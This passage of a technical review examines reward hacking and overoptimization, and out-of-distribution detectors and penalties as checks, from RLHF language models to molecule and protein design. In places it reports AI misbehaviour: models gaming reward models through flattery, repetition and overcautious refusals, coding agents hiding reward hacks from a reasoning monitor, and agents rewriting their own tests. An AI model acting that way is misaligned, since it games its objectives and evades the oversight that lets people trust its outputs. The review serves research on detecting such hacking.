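Language models provide a more direct test, because developers routinely optimize them against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimizing too far. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its judgments, and optimized a language model against the proxies. As KL divergence from the original model grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Per unit of divergence, reinforcement learning improved and then worsened the answers more slowly than best-of-N sampling did. Larger language models gained less from the optimization but over-optimized by about the same amount.

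Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of the amount of data. Let M be the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from, p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, K the allowed KL divergence in nats, and σ the standard deviation of the true reward. In their model, the true reward can rise by at most

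σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can gain only by choosing among the relevant answers in that group. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the limit from the data is 4.7 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 5.2. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow like log(pM), which is 10.3 nats in this example and 12.6 with ten times the data. Allowing more risks over-optimization. In experiments where a large reward model stood in for people and three smaller ones served as proxies, the predicted dependence on data fit the results with an R² between 97% and 99%.

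These results help an operator decide when to stop, but they describe averages over many answers. They don't identify which answers are hacks.

### Hacked answers as outliers in a compressed space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested whether individual hacked answers stand out. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses an answer into 128 or 256 numbers and then computes the reward from those numbers alone. If x is the text, s the compressed version and y the record of which answer people preferred, training maximizes

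I(s; y) − βI(x; s | y),

where I is mutual information. The first term rewards keeping whatever predicts people's preferences. The second penalizes keeping anything else, such as sheer length.

Yang, Yu and Desell proved that this kind of compression can blind a detector, but Miao and colleagues benefit from it. If the compressed space holds mostly what matters to people, an answer far from the others in that space probably differs from them in a way that matters. However, if a hack involves something the preference data didn't cover, the compression may remove the evidence of it.

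The detector compares answers written after reinforcement learning with answers from the same model before it. It works as follows:

1. Compress both sets of answers with InfoRM.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the earlier answers.
3. Measure the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new answer from that mean.
4. Compute the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least that far out, and flag the new answer if the probability is below 0.01.

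The last step assumes that the earlier answers follow a normal distribution, so their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. With 128 numbers, an ordinary answer has an average squared distance of 128, and the test flags anything above about 168. The share of new answers flagged is then used to measure how severe the hacking is. If the assumption holds, this share should be about 1% when nothing is wrong.

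Miao and colleagues applied this to four language models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts from 15 datasets. The hacked answers consistently lay far from the answers written before reinforcement learning, while the normal answers written afterward stayed among them. This also held when the models were trained against an ordinary reward model, so that the search did not use the distance in InfoRM's space. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. With the ordinary reward model, answer quality also fell in the later stages.

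Whether hacked answers appear as outliers depends heavily on the features and the distance measure. In the ordinary reward model's feature space, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. In InfoRM's space, Euclidean distances for hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all answers. An operator who had picked a standard reward model and a standard distance might have concluded that reward hacks aren't outliers.

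Another language model, GPT-4, labeled the answers as hacked or normal. Its instructions listed three signs of hacking: severe repetition, refusing harmless requests out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. These are familiar faults that a reader would notice. GPT-4 would have labeled a fluent, relevant but wrong answer as normal, so the study shows only that three known kinds of hack are outliers.

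The evidence is also mostly plots of the distances, with no AUROC or error rate to compare with those of other detectors. The actual false alarm rate may not be 1% either, because Miao and colleagues dropped the most extreme earlier answers before computing the mean and covariance, to make the data look more like a normal distribution. This makes the reference group tighter, so a larger share of ordinary answers could fall outside it.

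Even so, with Llama2-7B, using the signal to decide when to stop training against the ordinary reward model gave answers that GPT-4 rated higher than those from adding a KL penalty.

### When the distance becomes a penalty

Pan and colleagues had suggested that designers could put a detector into the training objective to remove unwanted behavior, and warned that the detector would then have to withstand optimization. Miao and colleagues took this step with their distance. In their penalized search, training maximizes

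E[r(x) − γD(x)],

where r is InfoRM's reward, D is the Mahalanobis distance and γ sets the weight of the penalty.

They also give a theoretical reason for this choice. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the compressed features, r(x) = θ · h(x), and the preference data leave a range of plausible weights θ around the best estimate θ̂. If that range consists of all θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂) ≤ B, where Σ measures how the features vary among the earlier answers, then the lowest plausible reward for an answer is

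θ̂ · h(x) − √B · √(h(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹h(x)).

The last factor is a Mahalanobis distance from zero, and Miao and colleagues then move the center to the average of the earlier answers. The data give little information about the reward in directions where the earlier answers hardly varied, so the worst-case reward falls quickly there. The penalty therefore resembles the worst-case planning of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. The derivation assumes that the reward is linear and that the answers people compared came from the same source as the earlier answers.

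GPT-4 compared answers from models trained with the distance penalty to answers from models trained on the same reward with no penalty or with the usual KL penalty. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the distance penalty won and lost, and the rest were ties. "Helpful" prompts are ordinary requests, and "harmless" prompts test how a model handles unsafe ones.

| Model | No penalty, helpful | No penalty, harmless | KL penalty, helpful | KL penalty, harmless |
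|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 to 24.2 | 39.2 to 16.3 | 57.0 to 13.0 | 30.0 to 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 to 20.8 | 43.6 to 17.9 | 62.4 to 16.8 | 32.0 to 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 to 19.4 | 42.0 to 20.3 | 50.7 to 15.9 | 33.3 to 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 to 28.1 | 34.8 to 19.6 | 51.2 to 17.0 | 31.6 to 27.5 |

The penalty made little difference on helpful prompts, where InfoRM had already stopped the visible hacking, but it helped much more on harmless prompts, where some hacking remained. The KL penalty was nearly as good on harmless prompts but much worse on helpful ones. Miao and colleagues attribute this to KL divergence restricting the probability of every word, which also blocks changes that would improve the answers.

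It is harder to tell whether the distance still identified hacking once the search was trying to keep it low. A falling distance doesn't show this by itself, because the search might have found hacks that lie close to the ordinary answers. But two measurements that don't use the distance also improved. GPT-4 labeled fewer answers as hacked, and answer quality no longer declined late in training. If the penalty had only shifted the search toward hacks that the distance missed, at least answer quality should still have declined.

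During training on harmless prompts, the share of flagged answers still rose when the penalty weight γ was below 0.1, but stayed low when it was 0.1 or more. GPT-4 also rated the answers best at 0.1. This suggests that under a weak penalty, the search did not learn to keep hacking while staying inside the boundary, so the detector still gave a warning.

This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the quality ratings, so no measurement would have caught a new kind of hack that GPT-4 also judged to be good. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained for a single pass over the prompts, which is much less optimization than a stronger search could apply. A direct test would have people judge how many of the answers that the detector accepts after penalized training are hacked.

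A penalty also only lowers the reward for distant answers, without ruling them out. With γ = 0.1, moving an answer from a distance of 11 to 20 reduces its reward by 0.9 points. A hack that gains two points from that move still raises the total reward, so the search would favor it, although a detector with a fixed threshold would have rejected it.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about measures that designers use during training. They judge that tracking the KL divergence of a model's outputs can't reliably detect hacking, because it adds up all changes regardless of direction. A model can exploit an easily produced feature, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on the total. They also warn that Goodhart's law applies to any measure designers use to stop or penalize training, because the measure comes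 under optimization pressure.

A calculation shows how far the distance in InfoRM's space avoids the problem with KL divergence. Suppose one compressed feature is 1 for flattering answers and 0 for all others, and a fraction q of answers are flattering before training. Making every answer flattering requires a KL divergence of log(1/q). On that feature, a flattering answer has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (1 − q)/q.

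| Flattering answers before training | KL divergence | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 999 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | 9 |

If flattery was rare before the search, the distance is far above the threshold of 168, while the KL divergence would fit within a budget of 10 nats, so the distance is the better measure for this kind of exploit. (The squared distance here equals the chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to KL divergence for a similar reason.) But if one answer in ten was already flattering, the feature adds only 9 to a squared distance that averages 128 for ordinary answers, and the test would usually accept the answer. Neither measure detects a fault that was common before the search began.

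Wang and colleagues describe a monitor that fared worse under optimization pressure than the penalty in the InfoRM experiment. The monitor read the written reasoning of coding agents and was good at detecting reward hacks. When training used its judgments, the agents could learn to keep hacking without mentioning it in their reasoning, and the monitor lost much of its value. An agent can change what it writes about its plans without changing the plans. A distance computed from the answer itself may be harder to satisfy in that way, which could be one reason Miao's penalty held up.

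Checks used only after training are not subject to this pressure, as Wang and colleagues point out. An operator could therefore penalize the search with one detector and keep a different one out of training for the final check. In the InfoRM experiments, GPT-4 in effect served as the final check. Without it, nobody could have told whether the low distances meant less hacking or only hacking that was harder to detect.

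## How much useful work the check would reject

A detector used for the final check can also reject good work. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor worries that a system held to natural examples could be limited to making burritos that look almost exactly like the ones people have made. Taylor sees no clear solution, because the designers would need a way to tell safe departures from unsafe ones, which is what they didn't know how to specify in the first place.

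Adding more varied examples doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose all the examples are beef burritos, and the designers add an equal number of bean burritos to show that more variety is fine. A system that makes only beef burritos matched the original examples exactly, but now it makes them twice as often as they occur among the examples, which counts as one bit of unnaturalness. Taylor suggests loosening the limit on unnaturalness as the set of examples grows.

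### The review load

Suppose an optimizer produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. A detector flags 95% of the bad outputs and 5% of the good ones. That is 95 bad outputs and 495 good ones, so 16% of the flagged outputs are bad. Reviewing the 590 flagged outputs at ten minutes each would take a person 98 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000.

This calculation assumes that most good outputs look like the human examples, but people often run a search because they want something new. Suppose 80% of the good outputs are novel, and the detector flags 95% of novel outputs and 5% of familiar ones, whether they are good or bad. It would then flag 77% of the good outputs.

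| | Good outputs mostly familiar | Good outputs mostly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Good outputs flagged | 495 | 7,623 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are bad | 16% | 1.2% |
| Review time | 98 hours | 1,286 hours |

Since 1% of all outputs were bad to begin with, a flag in the right-hand column is almost no evidence that an output is bad. The detector works as designed, but novel outputs are no longer much more likely to be bad than familiar ones.

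An operator could save the review time by discarding everything the detector flags, but would lose 5% of the good outputs in the left-hand column and 77% in the right-hand one. Discarding is worthwhile if the harm from a bad output is more than 5.2 times the benefit of a good one (495/95), or more than 80 times if most good outputs are novel. The harm from a poisoned burrito is easily above both thresholds, while the harm from a drug candidate that would fail its first laboratory test is probably below both.

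Real detectors can also be much less sensitive than this one. At the same rate of false alarms, SCALE caught only 40% of near outliers on ImageNet. If the bad outputs were that hard to detect, the operator would review 535 outputs, find 40 bad ones and miss the other 60.

### Where a prediction can be trusted

Drug design provides some of the best evidence on this trade-off, because chemists have long had to decide how far from known molecules they can trust a model's predictions. These models predict a molecule's properties, such as how strongly it blocks a protein, from its structure. The region in which a model predicts with a given reliability is called its applicability domain.

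A common way to draw the boundary is nearest-neighbor detection with k = 1, which compares a new molecule with the most similar molecule in the model's training data. Software lists the small structural features in each molecule. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If one molecule has 50 features, another has 40, and they share 30, their similarity is 30/(50 + 40 − 30) = 0.5. A new molecule is inside the domain if its similarity to the closest training molecule reaches a threshold.

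A molecule outside the domain may still be excellent, but its predicted score deserves little trust. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a 2025 review, explains that a generator guided by a score can in principle reach kinds of molecules that nobody has explored, but it may also exploit accidental patterns in the score. According to *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, a flawed score does fairly limited damage when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, and more when it guides the search.

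*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about language models that design molecules over many steps. These models may find molecules that score well but are unstable, toxic, hard to make or outside the predictor's reliable domain. An applicability domain deals directly with unreliable predictions. It offers less protection against toxicity, because a toxic molecule can closely resemble the training molecules.

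### Generators that exploit their predictors

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019), Renz and colleagues tested molecule generators for this kind of exploitation. The study used small models and is now mainly of historical interest. The team split data on which molecules act on a given protein into two halves. They trained a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, on one half and had three generators maximize its score.

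Two more forests served as controls. One was trained on the same half of the data with a different random seed, and the other on the half that the first forest had not used. The score that guided the search kept rising, while the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Molecules that really worked should have scored highly on all three forests. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. The control takes up a large part of the data, which leaves less for training the model that guides the search.

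Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, offered a less alarming explanation. They set aside a tenth of the original molecules, added close chemical variants of them, and compared the forests on this sample. In the dataset for EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs block, the molecules that the guiding forest rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the forest trained on the other half. The forests therefore disagreed about ordinary molecules before any search began. The datasets had at most 842 molecules each, and one had only 40 active ones. The gap during the search was no larger than this disagreement would predict.

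Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the forests agreed from the start, and began the search from molecules like those in the training data. The gap almost disappeared. This suggests that an applicability domain would not have fixed the original problem, because the forests already disagreed inside that domain. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't prove that generators never exploit a predictor.

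Agreement between the forests didn't guarantee drug-like molecules either. In both new tasks, one generator still produced molecules that no chemist would consider drug-like, with repeated copies of the same nitrogen-rich ring and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds. The control forests used the same structural features and predicted the same property as the guiding forest, so they couldn't be expected to score such molecules lower.

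### Keeping the search inside the domain

Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, built the boundary into the search. Their method, DyRAMO, designs molecules that have to do well on several properties at once. Each property i has its own predictor, trained on its own data. Let vᵢ be how desirable the predicted value is, wᵢ its weight, sᵢ the molecule's highest similarity to that predictor's training data, and ρᵢ the threshold. The reward is

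(Πᵢ vᵢ^wᵢ)^(1/Σᵢwᵢ) if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every i, and 0 otherwise.

A molecule outside any one of the domains gets no reward, however good its predicted properties are. This is stricter than the distance penalties used in training language models, which a large enough gain in reward can outweigh.

The thresholds are hard to choose. High thresholds make the predictions more reliable, but the domains may then have no molecules in common. Nobody knows in advance which combinations will work, and testing one requires a complete design run. With three properties and 80 possible thresholds for each, there are 512,000 combinations. DyRAMO tries 40 of them, using the results so far to choose the next. It rates each combination by multiplying the desirability of its thresholds by the average reward of the best 10% of molecules.

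Yoshizawa and colleagues used DyRAMO to design EGFR inhibitors that would also resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes. DyRAMO set thresholds of 0.66 for activity against EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. The example molecules were predicted to be potent, halving EGFR's activity at concentrations below 10 nanomolar. They also contained quinazoline, a ring structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors. Without the domains, the search also found molecules with good predicted properties, but they looked nothing like known inhibitors. Yoshizawa and colleagues count this as reward hacking, though they didn't make the molecules to test whether any worked.

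The domains still allowed useful discoveries. When Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data, DyRAMO designed one of them, gefitinib. In a harder test, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets, so that the domains would overlap less. DyRAMO again produced some of the missing EGFR inhibitors, which earlier laboratory measurements had shown to be active. Some of its other designs were in parts of chemical space that the training data didn't cover.

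These rediscoveries show that the check accepts at least some good molecules that weren't in the predictors' training data. They can't show how many good molecules it rejects, because a drug from a new chemical family would have received a reward of zero. Losing such drugs may matter little if chemists want a better version of a known type, but it is more serious if the known types have all failed.

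The loss of reliability also grows with the number of requirements. In a trial with 13 properties, DyRAMO could choose only between thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and it mostly chose low ones. The method loosens a boundary when the search can't succeed inside it, so the operator needs to check the final thresholds before trusting the results.

Even a strict threshold doesn't prevent errors caused by activity cliffs, in which two very similar molecules have very different effects. The prediction for a molecule can then be badly wrong even though the molecule is close to the training data. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest excluding molecules that another model predicts are near a cliff, but such models aren't yet reliable enough to catch them all.

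### Conservative models for offline design

Engineers face a similar problem when they have a fixed set of past designs and can't test new ones during the search. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on this problem and uses the term "objective hacking" for searches that exploit a model's errors in regions without data.

Instead of adding a separate detector, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, made the model itself more cautious. During training, a search starts from known designs and takes 50 steps toward higher predicted values. Training then lowers the predictions for the designs it reaches. If D is the set of known designs x with measured values y, μ is the distribution of designs that the search reaches, and f is the model, training minimizes

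½E_D[(f(x) − y)²] + α(E_μ[f(x)] − E_D[f(x)]).

The first term makes the model fit the data. The second lowers its predictions for designs the search reaches and raises them for known designs. Trabucco and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that if α is large enough, the model doesn't, on average, overestimate the designs the search can reach. But if α is too large, every new design looks worse than the known ones and the search never leaves the data, which is another form of Taylor's paralysis.

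The baseline was plain gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a design to raise the score an ordinary model predicts for it. Each method produced 128 designs per task. The table gives the median true score of those designs, averaged over eight trials. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Best known design | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
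| Body of a dog-like robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| DNA that binds to a protein | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |

Caution prevented most of the damage on the ant and dog tasks, where plain ascent produced designs far worse than the best known one. It lowered the median score by almost a fifth on the superconductor and DNA tasks, where the ordinary model was reliable enough for plain ascent to succeed. The DNA result is better evidence of a real loss because that task uses exact measurements. In the superconductor task, another learned model supplied the "true" scores, so plain ascent may have benefited from errors that the two models shared.

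An operator who can test all 128 designs and keep the best loses less by using the conservative model. On the DNA task, the best design scored 0.945 with the conservative model and 0.977 with plain ascent, a difference within the variation between trials. The conservative model was also the only method whose best design beat the best known one on every task.

Trabucco and colleagues also tried a simpler cautious method, which trains several ordinary models and optimizes the lowest of their predictions. Its median score was higher than the conservative model's on superconductors (0.471) and DNA (0.645), but only 0.185 on the ant robot. Using the lowest prediction doesn't help much when all the models overestimate the same designs.

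### Later benchmarks

The tasks come from the benchmark suite *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022). In *SOO-Bench*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that nobody maintains *Design-Bench* any longer. They also object that its datasets are narrow in one fixed way, so it can't show how a method behaves as the known designs become less varied. Their replacement lets researchers remove a chosen share of the best and worst designs from the data. It covers tasks such as planning spacecraft routes and designing welded beams.

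SOO-Bench also measures whether a search stays above the best known design throughout, which matters because an operator usually can't tell when to stop. Its score is the harmonic mean of two ratios. The optimality ratio is the average true value along the search divided by the value of the best known design. The stability ratio is the same average divided by the best value the search reached.

For example, suppose the best known design is worth 10. A bold search passes through designs worth 11, 14, 12 and 7, and a cautious one through designs worth 11, 11.5, 11.5 and 12. The bold search finds the best design but scores 0.92, while the cautious search scores 1.05. This ranking is sensible for someone who has to build the last design without testing the others, but it undervalues the bold search for someone who can test all four.

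Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management*, tried to reduce the cost of caution by separating unfamiliar designs from infeasible ones, meaning designs that break a requirement. Many earlier methods treat both as a single risk. Their method, COOREM, learns a separate risk score for each and adjusts the search accordingly:

| | Feasible | Infeasible |
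|---|---|---|
| Familiar | normal step forward | large step forward, to leave the region |
| Unfamiliar | small step back | step back |

A familiar design can thus count as bad, which a plain novelty detector doesn't allow. But the search still moves away from an unfamiliar design that appears feasible because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, the feasibility estimate may be wrong so far from the data. The separation therefore helps most to catch bad designs that look normal and does less to keep good ones that look unfamiliar.

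### Confidence intervals for designed proteins

Another option is to keep an unfamiliar design but report how uncertain its predicted value is. Conformal prediction can do this by giving a range of plausible values, usually set to contain the true value 90% of the time. But it assumes that new items come from the same source as the old ones, which isn't true when a search picks the new items. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to this case.

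They make use of an advantage that the operator of a search has over most people who face unfamiliar data. The operator chose the search procedure, so the probability of each design is often known or easy to estimate. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Give each past item, and the new design, a weight equal to its probability under the search divided by its probability in the training data.
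2. Pick a candidate value y for the new design. For every item, including the new design, compute the prediction error of a model trained on all the others.
3. Keep y if the new design's error is no larger than the 90th percentile of the weighted errors.
4. Repeat for other values of y.

Because the search depends on the training data, the full version also recomputes the weights each time it leaves out an item or changes y.

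The weight is the same kind of ratio that Taylor's limit uses. Suppose there are 99 past items with a weight of 1 each, and the search makes the new design 12 times as likely as it was in the training data. The design then has 12/111, or 11%, of the total weight. The past errors have only 89%, which is short of the required 90%, so every value of y passes and the interval is infinite. With 10,000 past items whose weights average 1, this would happen only if the new design's weight exceeded about 1,100. More data therefore allow a search to go further before the interval becomes infinite.

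Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions, with two options at each. Laboratory measurements gave the true brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 variants. They trained a simple model on 96, 192 or 384 of these measurements. The search then picked each variant with a probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ meant a stronger search.

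Over 2,000 trials for each setting, the intervals for blue fluorescence contained the true value at about the intended rate, and never much above it (92.4% at most). With λ at 4 or more, many designs had a brightness of around 1.5, while most training proteins were below 0.5. But the intervals widened as λ grew. With 96 training proteins and λ = 4, many covered the entire range of possible brightness, so they were no use for choosing a protein.

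The right amount of caution depended on the property. For blue fluorescence with 384 training proteins, stronger searches kept increasing the chance that even the low end of the interval would beat one of the original proteins. For red fluorescence, this chance started to fall once λ passed 2, but the predicted brightness kept rising, so an operator who looked only at the predictions would have had no reason to stop.

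A larger experiment used more than eight million variants of a virus shell that can carry genes into cells. The intervals again contained the true value about 90% of the time. Almost none were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a λ of 4 or 5 as an acceptable balance. The average true quality of the designs was still rising at those values, so stopping there gives up some performance for more certainty.

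The 90% guarantee is an average over many designs, so it doesn't apply to a particular design that an operator selects because its interval looks good. It also requires that every design the search can produce had some chance of appearing in the training data, so it doesn't cover items that are off-support in the strict sense. Both experiments met this requirement because their "designs" were sequences that laboratories had already measured.

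### When an independent test exists

Everything so far concerns outputs whose true value is hard to check. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A limit of ten bits of unnaturalness would have let the program play it at most one time in ten.

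AlphaGo won the game. One win doesn't prove that the unusual move was good, but anyone can test it by playing on from that position, since the rules of Go determine who wins. Lee won the fourth game after a move that AlphaGo's model had also given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. A check that rejected moves people rarely play would have excluded both moves.

Mathematics offers an even cleaner test. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its solutions in Lean, a proof-checking language. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician would have thought of that step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem,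 but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

Where such a test exists, novelty is no reason to reject an output. In the review example with mostly novel outputs, the detector flagged 95 bad outputs and 7,623 good ones. Suppose an independent test passes all the good outputs and one in 1,000 of the bad ones. After testing, the flagged outputs would contain about 0.1 bad ones on average. Rejecting everything flagged would remove those too, but would lose all 7,623 good outputs.

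The test has to measure what people want, and the search must not be able to change the test. The coding agents that rewrote their own tests met neither condition. Drug candidates are an intermediate case. A laboratory can measure fairly quickly whether a molecule blocks EGFR, and the result doesn't depend on how strange the molecule looks. Finding out whether the molecule harms patients can take years of trials, which a company can afford for only a few molecules. Measuring distance from known drugs could still help the company decide which molecules need extra safety tests first.
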